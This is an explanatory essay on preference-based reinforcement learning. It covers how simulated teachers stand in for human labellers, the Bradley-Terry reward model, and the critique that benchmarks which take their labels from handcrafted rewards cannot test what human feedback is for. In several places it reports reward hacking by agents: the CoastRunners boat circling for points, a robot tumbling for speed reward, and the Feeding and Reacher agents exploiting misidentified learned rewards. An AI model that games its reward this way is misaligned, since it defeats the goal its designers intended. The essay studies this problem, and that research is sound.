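# Synthetic preferences and real human feedback: when a method stops being a human-feedback method

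## Learning from preferences and simulating the person who gives them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator. At each step the agent observes the situation and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the total reward. A designer usually writes the reward function by hand, as a formula based on things a computer can measure, such as distance covered, points scored, or the angle of a joint.

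Writing that formula is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often cannot define success formally, and that a bare signal of success may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers then add rewards for things that usually accompany success, but the agent may collect those rewards without succeeding, which researchers call reward hacking. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal was to finish the race quickly, but the agent earned more reward by spinning its boat in a circle while it caught fire and crashed into other boats.

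Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned one. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A reward model, usually a neural network, is fitted to those choices, and the agent trains on the reward it predicts. This is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't specify or demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

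When people's judgements specify the task, the method is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann and colleagues find that researchers don't clearly separate the two terms, and they treat RLHF as the broader one because human feedback can also include ratings, corrections or advice in plain language.

In many experiments, a program, rather than a person, compares the clips. It totals each clip's rewards using a reward function that somebody wrote beforehand, and picks the clip with the higher total. Its choices are synthetic preferences, and the program is a simulated teacher.

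### The training loop

The standard form of the loop comes from Christiano and colleagues. First, the agent acts in its environment and the system stores what happened. Early clips are of little use for comparison, because an untrained agent moves at random and one clip is about as good as another. PEBBLE, an algorithm that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, therefore has the agent explore before anyone compares clips. While exploring, the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips at least differ from each other.

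Next the system picks pairs of segments to show. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, one or two seconds in the 2017 experiments. Answers are scarce, so it helps to ask about informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamples of the answers so far, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

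The teacher then labels each pair of segments with two weights: (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is better, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equally good. A teacher who cannot compare the segments may decline to label them, and the system drops the pair.

Fitting the reward model to these labels takes some mathematics. The model assigns a number to every step. Write R(A) for the sum of those numbers over segment A, and R(B) for the sum over segment B. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the sums into a probability:

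P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Dividing through by exp R(A) shows that only the lead matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The probability is one half when there is no lead, and it rises towards one along a logistic curve as the lead grows. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other.

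Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels probable. For a label with weights y(A) and y(B), the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[y(A) log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) log P(B preferred to A)]

and the system minimises its sum or average over all stored comparisons. Suppose the model currently gives A a lead of 0.5, which makes the probability of A about 0.62. If the teacher chose A, the loss is 0.47. If the teacher chose B, it is 0.97, and the correction pushes R(A) down and R(B) up. If the teacher called a tie, the loss is 0.72, and it shrinks as the two totals approach each other.

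Comparisons don't fully determine the reward function. If two segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted preference stays the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. They also assume that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. People make some errors even on easy pairs, but without this assumption, the predicted chance of an error would approach zero as the difference in total reward grows.

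In the last step, the agent trains on the learned rewards using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. New labels keep changing the rewards, which complicates training, so PEBBLE recomputes the rewards for all its stored experience after every update of the reward model.

The loop then repeats with a better agent and fresh clips. This repetition matters because when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever.

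### Putting a program in the teacher's place

The loop needs a label for each pair and works the same way whatever the source of the label. Researchers were already using programs to supply labels before deep learning entered the field. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, built what they call an automated expert. They designed a good policy by hand for each of four benchmark problems, including balancing a bicycle. Given two short runs from the same starting point, the program estimated how far each one strayed, step by step, from what the hand-designed policy would have done, and tended to choose the closer one. Random noise made it err more often when the two distances were similar. The learner received no reward, and Wilson and colleagues used the reward function only to grade the result.

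Their learner also assumed that answers arise in exactly this way, including the noise, so its model of the teacher was guaranteed to be correct. Christiano and colleagues, who borrowed much of the query format, call this feedback "synthetic", in quotation marks, and doubt whether the method would work with real people.

For their own comparison runs, they used a simpler program, which they call a synthetic oracle. It adds up the true rewards in each segment and always labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. It doesn't need a target policy, only a reward function, which every standard benchmark task includes. It gives the same label whether the totals differ by 0.01 or by 100.

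Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected in *B-Pref* that people are not perfect teachers, and built a benchmark around flawed simulated teachers. Their program, SimTeacher, takes two segments and the task's reward function, then performs the following steps in order.

1. It adds up the rewards in each segment. If the larger total is below a skip threshold, it returns no label. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
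2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it returns (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions. A rationality constant β multiplies both totals: at β = 0 the draw is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the higher total always wins. A discount γ shrinks the weight of earlier steps. In a segment of H steps, the reward at step t counts γ to the power H − t, so the last step has full weight. This stands for a short-sighted viewer who remembers the end of a clip best.
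4. With probability ε it reverses the result, as if the teacher had pressed the wrong key.

The benchmark creates its six teachers by changing one of the oracle's settings at a time. A small example shows how they differ. Segment A earns rewards of 4, 1 and 1 over three steps, for a total of 6. Segment B earns 0.5, 2 and 3, for a total of 5.5.

| Teacher | Setting that differs from the oracle | Answer for A and B |
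|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | A, by 6 to 5.5 |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A 62% of the time, B 38% |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | no label if the threshold is above 6, otherwise A |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | a tie at a threshold of 1 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B, by 5.205 to 5.14 |

The myopic result comes from weighting the three steps by 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Segment A's large first reward shrinks from 4 to 3.24, so its total is 3.24 + 0.9 + 1 = 5.14. Segment B keeps most of its value because its larger rewards come later, and its total is 0.405 + 1.8 + 3 = 5.205. B is only slightly ahead, and a discount of 0.95 would leave A ahead. The same γ of 0.9 has a much larger effect in the benchmark's locomotion tasks, where a segment has 50 steps. The first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight, and the final ten steps have about 65% of the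 total weight.

The skip and tie tests use undiscounted totals. A teacher with both γ = 0.9 and a tie threshold of 1 would call A and B a tie, since those totals differ by only 0.5. Lee and colleagues note that the flaws would be easy to combine, but they test each one separately to isolate its effect.

Fixed thresholds would mean different things in different tasks because reward scales differ, so the benchmark sets both thresholds at a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a stretch as long as the segment. If an agent collects 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 30 per 50-step segment, and the threshold is 3. The threshold is near zero for an agent that collects almost no reward, so the Skip teacher becomes pickier as the agent improves. This is a sensible way to imitate rising standards, but it requires the agent's true average score, which can't be computed without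 access to the reward function.

### How agents fared with each teacher

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, which they call PrefPPO, with the six teachers. Two tasks involved walking, one with a two-legged robot and one with a four-legged robot. In the other two, a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into a target. Each result summarises ten runs. For walking, they divided the agent's true total reward by that of an agent trained directly on the reward function, so a score of 1 means that the agent trained on comparisons did equally well. For the arm, they counted successes.

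PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the environments. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that give wrong labels. Skip and Equal withhold or soften some answers but never prefer the worse segment. The Mistake teacher prefers it in one case out of ten, which was enough to hurt performance considerably. Lee and colleagues tried a standard remedy, softening every label slightly so that none is treated as certain, but it helped very little.

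The Stoc teacher causes trouble for the learner, which is a little surprising because its answers follow the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. With a limited budget of questions, a correct model of the teacher does not seem to be enough. When 38 in 100 answers about a pair like A and B are wrong, a learner needs many answers to find out which is better.

On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, Skip and Equal teachers produced better agents than the oracle. Lee and colleagues report this without explaining it. A plausible cause, though this is only a guess, is that the oracle picks a winner even when the two options in a pair hardly differ, which trains the reward model to exaggerate the gap between them. A tie indicates that the gap is small. In a further test on the same robot, choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty led to more ties from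 the Equal teacher than other ways of choosing, and still produced the best agents.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, cite these results, particularly the damage from 10% wrong labels, as a main reason for their method, which filters out suspicious labels and reverses the most suspicious ones. They tested it on the Mistake teacher because that had proved the most harmful, and they expected a method that could handle it to adapt to easier cases. This was a reasonable engineering choice, but it also made a random flip, equally likely on an obvious pair and on a close one, the model of human error that a method had to handle.

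### Why researchers simulate, and how often

Saving money is a weak reason to simulate the teacher for a single training run, but a stronger one when an experiment needs many runs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. In B-Pref, PEBBLE's budget for a manipulation task goes up to 20,000 comparisons. The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and at that pace one such run would take a person 17 to 28 hours. Testing one algorithm on one task, with ten runs for each of six teachers, would take more than 1,000 hours.

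Using a program also avoids delays, because it returns labels immediately at any hour, while contractors work in shifts and at uneven speeds. A program produces the same kind of label every time, which makes controlled experiments possible. In the 2017 paper, each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic feedback average three or five runs. When Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one by one to see which mattered, they used synthetic labels throughout.

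Muslimani and Taylor used both simulated teachers and people to test a way of using poor-quality behaviour as extra training data. With simulated teachers, they did 360 training runs, running four algorithms in nine environments five times each, both with and without their method. Their study with people had 16 participants and two environments, which they chose because a few dozen preferences were enough to solve them. Each session still lasted between an hour and an hour and a half.

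The remaining reason to simulate a teacher is that the correct answer is known. The reward function that generates the labels can also grade the trained agent, giving a number that other laboratories can reproduce. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, so a standard benchmark with human teachers has nothing to measure against. Christiano and colleagues likewise grade agents numerically only on tasks with a known reward function. On other tasks they can only judge the agent by watching it, and they remark that these are the tasks where the method would be useful in practice. The known answer exists because someone wrote down the reward function, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

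Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. They searched Google for "preference learning", "reinforcement learning from human feedback" and "preference based reinforcement learning", and followed citations of well-known papers, including the 2017 paper and PEBBLE. They included only conference, journal and workshop papers with experiments, and excluded all work on large language models, so the figure applies to robotics, games and similar control problems, not to chatbots.

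Their list has a narrow majority, with 22 studies that used outside participants and 23 that did not. One paper, by Katherine Metcalf and colleagues from 2023, appears on both sides. If that is a duplicate and the paper did use outside participants, the split is 22 to 22, so it is safer to say that about half the studies had no outside participants. Studies on the "without" side may still have used some human labels, because the list does not count feedback from a paper's own authors as a human test. PEBBLE is on that side, but Lee and colleagues list it among the works that trained agents with feedback from real humans.

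Even among the studies with outside participants, only 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom they represented. Four studies didn't say how many participants they had, and the rest reported between 4 and 143. A study can also count as tested with people when most of its results come from a simulated teacher, as in the 2017 paper, where most of the curves use synthetic labels.

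Recent work still simulates the teacher but gives it more complex flaws. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) replaces the single teacher with four simulated experts in the style of B-Pref, and also covers experts who systematically prefer the worse segment. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces random errors with errors that depend on the segments, for instance on how similar the two are.

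## Whether a simulated teacher brings the handcrafted reward back

Christiano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues present preference-based reinforcement learning as a way to do without handcrafted rewards, yet most of their experiments used a program that reads one. This invites a short argument:

1. Researchers want the method for tasks whose reward function nobody can write.
2. A simulated teacher computes every label from a reward function that somebody wrote.
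3. An experiment with a simulated teacher therefore shows that a learner can recover a written reward function from comparisons. It does not show that a person can teach an agent a goal that nobody has written down.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *PrefCLM*, a paper on using language models to teach robots, that programs of this kind mean "the reintroduction of reward engineering". They accept such programs for benchmarking but consider them unsuitable for real use. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) calls the practice a compromise that researchers accept because they can't get immediate human feedback during training.

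*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023), which is about running studies with human labellers, gives the fullest argument on this question. A program can compute labels for games and benchmark tasks because they come with a score function. Human feedback would be most useful for tasks that have no such function, such as driving a car or caring for a patient. Synthetic labels can therefore help someone evaluate a method, but not apply it.

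Kaufmann and colleagues still want synthetic feedback to be a "core component" of any test suite, because it is cheap and consistent. But they object to relying on it alone, because human labellers get tired, misunderstand the task, disagree with one another and answer late.

They also criticise how studies with simulated teachers usually compare methods, which is by the number of labels needed to reach a given performance. Some questions are harder for people than others. Suppose one method needs 500 comparisons that take a person ten seconds each, and another needs 800 that take four. The first takes 83 minutes and the second takes 53, even though the second needs more labels. A program answers both kinds of question instantly, so these studies don't measure the difference in time.

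The practical half of this case is hard to dispute, since anyone who has the reward function can train the agent on it directly. However, in experiments by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Comparisons might therefore be a way to reshape a known reward, but that is different from teaching an unknown goal. Most of the disagreement is about the other half of the case, which concerns what an experiment with synthetic labels is evidence for.

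### How much of the reward the labels carry

One defence of simulated teachers is that the learner never sees the reward function. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) defends its simulated labels this way, stating that the agent has no access to the models that generate them during pretraining or deployment.

Christiano and colleagues changed their robot tasks so that the agent had to learn the goal from comparisons. In the standard versions, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which tells the agent something about the task even without a reward. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons. They also removed the usual penalty for large torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque. Both changes were sensible, but they were also reward design, done by hand to make the experiment work.

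As the defence says, the learner sees only comparisons, so the experiment does test learning from them. But the labels still give the learner information about the reward function, and how much they give depends on the teacher.

An oracle's label for a single pair shows only which segment has the higher total reward. Repeating the query adds no information, because the oracle always gives the same answer. Doubling every reward would not change any label, but labels across many pairs do narrow down the rewards' relative sizes. Suppose that a pause earns 0, a step earns 1 and a leap earns some unknown amount. If the oracle prefers a leap and two pauses to two steps and a pause, a leap is worth more than 2. If it prefers three steps to a leap and two pauses, a leap is worth less than 3. Comparing longer segments would narrow the range further.

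A teacher that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula also gives away the size of the gap, because the size determines how often the teacher contradicts itself. Suppose segment A leads segment B by 2. The teacher then chooses A with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−2)], or about 88% of the time. A learner that doesn't know the gap can ask about the pair n times, find the share p of answers that favour A, and turn the formula around:

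gap = ln[p / (1 − p)]

In 1,000 answers, A should win about 881 times, and ln(881/119) is 2.00. The standard error of this estimate is roughly

1 / √[n p (1 − p)] = 1 / √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12) ≈ 0.1

so the learner would usually put the gap between 1.8 and 2.2. Wide gaps are harder to measure. With a gap of 6, the teacher chooses B only two or three times in 1,000, and the standard error is about 0.6.

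Practical systems spread their questions over many pairs instead of asking the same one 1,000 times. The reward model pools the answers because one function has to account for all of them. With few labels, noise in the answers mostly does harm, as it did in B-Pref. With enough labels, that noise, supposedly a human weakness, helps the learner measure the written reward more completely than it could from a perfect teacher's answers.

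*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* proves that if comparisons from several teachers of unknown reliability overlap enough, the labels determine the reward function except for an added constant and a possible reversal of sign. The constant is harmless, but the sign matters a great deal because the labels fit equally well if the learner reverses every reward and treats the reliable teachers as adversarial. The method relies on reliable teachers outnumbering adversarial ones. In synthetic experiments where they did, it found the right sign about 99% of the time. This is a good result for the algorithm, but it measures the recovery of a reward function that the researchers already had.

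### When teacher and learner share a formula

Another defence is that simulation studies always start from a known truth. To check an estimation method, a statistician generates data from known values and sees whether the method recovers them. This is reasonable, but researchers who depend on such tests also know that they can be made too easy.

The term "inverse crime" comes from the study of inverse problems, in which one works back from measurements to what produced them, such as from reflected waves to the shape of an object. Colton and Kress coined it in a 1992 textbook for using the same model to generate synthetic data and to invert them. Wirgin's *The inverse crime* quotes them as wanting the program that generates the data to have "no connection" to the program that inverts them. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) explains that using one model for both can make the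 reconstruction error artificially small.

Preference learning is an inverse problem too. The teacher turns rewards into labels, and the learner infers the rewards from those labels. B-Pref's Stoc teacher and the reward model both use the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Wilson and colleagues matched their teacher and learner in 2012. An oracle uses the same formula without the noise, so it still shares the learner's assumption that a clip's value is the sum of the rewards at its steps. If a person judged a clip by its worst moment, that assumption would be wrong, and no test with an oracle would reveal the error.

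The overlap is only partial. *Data driven regularization by projection* argues that it does not commit an inverse crime, even though one model generated both its training and test data, because its method learns from examples and never uses that model to invert anything. This argument partly applies to preference learning, where the reward model is a neural network that starts without the formula for the reward. But the loss function includes the rule that turns rewards into labels, so the learner has the correct rule for that step in advance.

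Wirgin thinks Colton and Kress were too harsh on tests that use the same model to generate and invert the data. He gives a good example in which a wave bounces off a flat mirror, and the task is to work out the mirror's position from the reflection. Even with a shared model, infinitely many evenly spaced positions fit a single measurement. A second measurement at another frequency rules out the false ones. So such a test can still fail, and the failure shows that the data don't determine a unique answer. Wirgin also shows that using different models adds its own error, which can be large.

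Another excuse is that the inverse crime may not matter for comparing methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) asks "Are we committing the inverse crime?" and concedes that by the usual definition one could say so. The paper expected its methods to rank the same even if the test images were made differently, and the ranking did stay the same when the blur filter was varied.

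This is probably the best defence of B-Pref, whose purpose is to compare algorithms, but it requires a similar check. B-Pref supplies part of that check, because its Myopic and Mistake teachers depart from the formula that the learner assumes, and Lee and colleagues don't tell the learner which flaw its teacher has. The rest requires labels from people. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which used labels from both people and programs, warns that evaluation with programs can be misleading.

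Imaging researchers usually test a method first with a shared model and then with an independent one. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for mapping electrical conductivity inside an object, treats using the same model to simulate the data and reconstruct the image as a natural first test, and recommends an independent model for the next. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains on simulated wave data from one numerical solver and tests on data from less precise solvers.

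The closest equivalent among these preference studies is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which trains language models with 9 billion parameters. Its simulated judge is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The judge's choices are therefore more complex than the behaviour of the models being trained, and the researchers hope this makes their results more likely to carry over to people. The judge still draws each choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, so half of the overlap remains.

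### Errors are still measured from the reward

Defenders of simulated teachers also point out that the newer ones make mistakes. This addresses the complaint that an oracle is too perfect, but the labels still come from a handcrafted reward. Every step of SimTeacher uses the segments' rewards except the random flip at the end, which only reverses an answer already computed from them.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of simulated teacher by their errors. A Bradley-Terry teacher errs mostly on close pairs, in a way that a reward function can account for. A teacher that flips labels at random also gets easy pairs wrong, producing labels "that no reward function can explain". Random flips make the task harder for the learner without changing its goal. If a teacher flips 10% of its answers independently, the majority of three answers about the same pair is right 97% of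 the time. With enough labels, the errors average out and the learner is still fitting the written reward.

A person may instead disagree with the reward function. Someone who thinks a robot should stay upright will reject a fast but clumsy run every time, and asking more questions will only confirm this preference. A simulated teacher built on a reward for speed could reproduce these answers only as errors, even though they accurately reflect what the person wants.

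Later refinements keep this structure. The segment-dependent errors in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* are more realistic than a uniform rate of flips, but they still model how people miss the right answer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which is about the diversity of human preferences, adapts the flaws of B-Pref's simulated teachers to feedback on one segment at a time. Its noisy teacher compares a score from a script with a threshold, so the script also defines the answer the imperfect human was supposed to give.

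### Specifying a goal and judging behaviour

Human feedback can also depend on a goal that someone has already specified in words. The contractors in the 2017 experiments received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. A labeller with strict instructions may apply a rule that is not very different from a formula.

A handcrafted reward and a person comparing clips differ in when the judgement happens. A reward function has to score everything the agent might do, including behaviour its author never imagined. A person comparing clips only has to judge what is on the screen, and can object to something they would never have thought to forbid. That is how Christiano and colleagues could teach their robot to do backflips. With a simulated teacher this difference disappears, because the reward function determines its judgement of every possible clip before training begins.

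Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward at each step equal to its forward speed in metres per second. It can walk upright at 1.0 or tumble forward at 1.4. Over a 50-step segment, walking earns 50 and tumbling earns 70, so the oracle prefers tumbling every time. The reward model learns to reward speed, and the agent learns to tumble, collecting 1,400 points in a 1,000-step episode. An agent trained directly on the reward function would also tumble and earn the same score. B-Pref's measure divides the first agent's score by the second's, so the result is a perfect 1.

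Now suppose a person labels the clips and prefers the ones where the robot stays on its feet. The agent walks, collects 1,000 points and scores 0.71. The person has prevented reward hacking, but the benchmark records a 29% loss.

An experiment that takes both its labels and its scoring reward from one formula therefore can't show whether preferences protect against flaws in that formula. Lee and colleagues list protection from reward exploitation among the promising results of preference-based learning, but their benchmark can't test it. The benchmark also can't detect problems caused by human labellers' errors. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a case in which labellers couldn't judge depth in a flat video, so the learned reward failed to capture the intended behaviour. An agent can exploit such a weakness by doing whatever looks right on the screen. A program that reads positions directly from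 the simulator doesn't make this error.

### What perfect labels can expose

Reward hacking can also begin at a later stage, when the reward model learns something other than the function that generated the labels. Synthetic labels are very good for studying this because researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did so on three tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

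For each task, they trained an expert agent on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time to get runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs. They then fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a new agent on it for a million steps. The table compares that agent with one trained directly on the true reward, with results averaged over three training runs.

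| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models predicted the teacher's answers well, but agents trained on them performed badly. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for these agents than for agents trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation was not the cause. In Feeding, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward but −27 under the true one. The agent trained on the true reward scored 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one.

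The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then past it, behind the person's head. In most of the training runs the spoon approached from the front, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth nearly always meant a better run. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance when it should have used the absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling below zero once the spoon has passed the mouth. In Reacher, fast joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The agent then folded its arm and spun far faster than in the training data, so even the small weight produced a large score.

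Tien and colleagues could then change one condition at a time. Removing inputs that had no influence on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher agent. Removing such inputs didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was distance, which does affect the true reward.

Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model was worse. When the Feeding reward model observed everything the true reward depended on, the agent succeeded 97% of the time in this comparison. The agent succeeded only 4% of the time when the reward model lacked information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling what was on it. An agent whose observations lacked the same information, but which was trained on the true reward, still succeeded 99% of the time. This also bears on the inverse crime, because a benchmark whose reward model observes every quantity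 in the reward formula leaves out a difficulty that people's preferences are likely to cause, since nobody can list everything a person responds to.

They also tried B-Pref's flawed teachers. The reward models trained with the Stochastic and Skip teachers matched or beat the oracle's on test accuracy but produced far worse agents. In one set of runs, the Stochastic teacher mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, and adding more data seemed to make the result worse. A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely train on it, even when the labels are perfect.

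These experiments don't measure how common such failures are, since Tien and colleagues chose the three tasks because the problem occurs in them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reward model was roughly correct when trained on the two larger datasets. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs. Some success on standard benchmarks may likewise be due to how easy their handcrafted rewards are to recover.

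Tien and colleagues also collected all the main comparisons before training the agent, whereas the usual method keeps collecting comparisons of new clips during training. New comparisons might have corrected the Feeding robot. An oracle shown a clip of the spoon behind the person's head would have ranked it lower, because the true reward penalises distance from the mouth. New comparisons would not help with the tumbling robot, because its reward has no term for posture and an oracle would still rank the faster clip higher.

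## How human comparisons differ from computed ones

A person's labels may differ from a simulated teacher's because the reward function leaves out something the person cares about, such as a robot staying upright. They can also differ when the reward function matches what the person wants. The simulated teacher only adds up the rewards in each clip, while a person may also consider where the agent is heading or whether it made a sensible choice.

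### Partial return and regret

The sum of the rewards within a segment is its partial return. For a segment of H steps,

partial return = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H)

This is what the oracle compares, and what the standard reward model assumes people compare. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, which is how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Write V for the most reward an agent can still collect from a given position if it acts optimally from then on. When every action has a predictable result,

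regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

The bracketed term is the best final total still possible after the segment, so regret is the amount by which the segment's actions lowered the best possible total. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is 6 steps away, so V(start) is −6. The agent walks 3 steps towards the goal in one segment and 3 steps away from it in the other.

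| Segment | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | −3 | −6 − (−3 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the goal | −3 | −9 | −6 − (−3 − 9) = 6 |

Each step in the wrong direction wastes two points, one for the step and one for undoing it. The oracle scores the two walks equally. A person who judged by regret, with the same logistic curve as before, would choose the first segment with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−6)], or more than 99% of the time. None of B-Pref's other teachers distinguishes the two walks either, because they all start from the rewards inside the segment. For example, the Myopic teacher with γ = 0.9 gives both walks a total of −2.71.

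The two rules disagree because behaviour is cut into short segments. If two segments start in the same state and both run until the task ends, V(start) cancels out and V(end) is zero, so in a predictable task the two rules give the same answer.

Human and computed comparisons can also differ when an action's results are random. Knox and colleagues measure regret using the action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. An oracle ranks a win above the safe action and a loss below it whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of its labels can show whether the agent should gamble. A teacher who judged by regret would prefer the gamble if the prize were 11, even in a clip where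 it lost, and the safe action if the prize were 9.

### Which rule fits people's answers

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game about driving a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. In the game, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock took away $1. After learning these values and driving the van on practice maps, participants each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

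This is a fairly clean test because everyone was taught the reward function. A participant who disagreed with the oracle had either misunderstood the rewards or used them differently, and the filtering was meant to remove the misunderstandings.

Knox and colleagues then calculated the cross-entropy loss of the answers under each rule, fitting only the scale of the rewards. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, which partial return lowered to 0.62 and regret to 0.57. This means the rules gave a participant's actual answer a probability of roughly 54% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" can't score better than 0.69. Regret clearly describes the answers better, but it still predicts any single answer poorly.

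I find a second analysis more convincing as evidence about what people attend to, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more, as measured by the change in V from the segment's start to its end. The rank correlation was about 0.3, which a rule that only adds up rewards can't explain.

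The regret rule assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that bad moves were obvious but the best route was often hard to find, which tested the rule under imperfect conditions. Even so, a small grid is much easier to judge than a video of a robot.

A program can also label by regret, since V comes from the same reward function, and Knox and colleagues built one that does. But this requires the optimal behaviour in advance, which is hard to find for a task that nobody has solved.

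### People and scripts on harder tasks

*Preference Transformer* compared human labels with those of a scripted oracle on simulated robot tasks and found high disagreement on every task measured. In one pair of clips from AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, the person took account of the direction the robot was moving in, but the script did not. In another pair, the script chose the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, and the person chose the other robot. With a two-legged walker, the script did not account for a fall.

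Regret would explain these examples quite well. An ant lying on its back near the goal has a good position but poor prospects, and so does one walking the wrong way. *Preference Transformer* offers a different explanation, in which the value of a moment depends on what came before it and some moments count more than others:

score = w(1)r(1) + w(2)r(2) + … + w(H)r(H)

In this model, each reward r can depend on the clip so far, and each weight w on the whole clip. Partial return is the special case in which every weight is 1 and the rewards don't depend on earlier steps. When the researchers fitted the model to human labels, the weights rose sharply at critical events, such as a turn towards the goal or a flip. The model can also fit someone who judges a clip by its worst moment. Because it is so flexible, it predicts little about people until it is fitted to their labels, whereas regret makes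 a definite prediction in advance.

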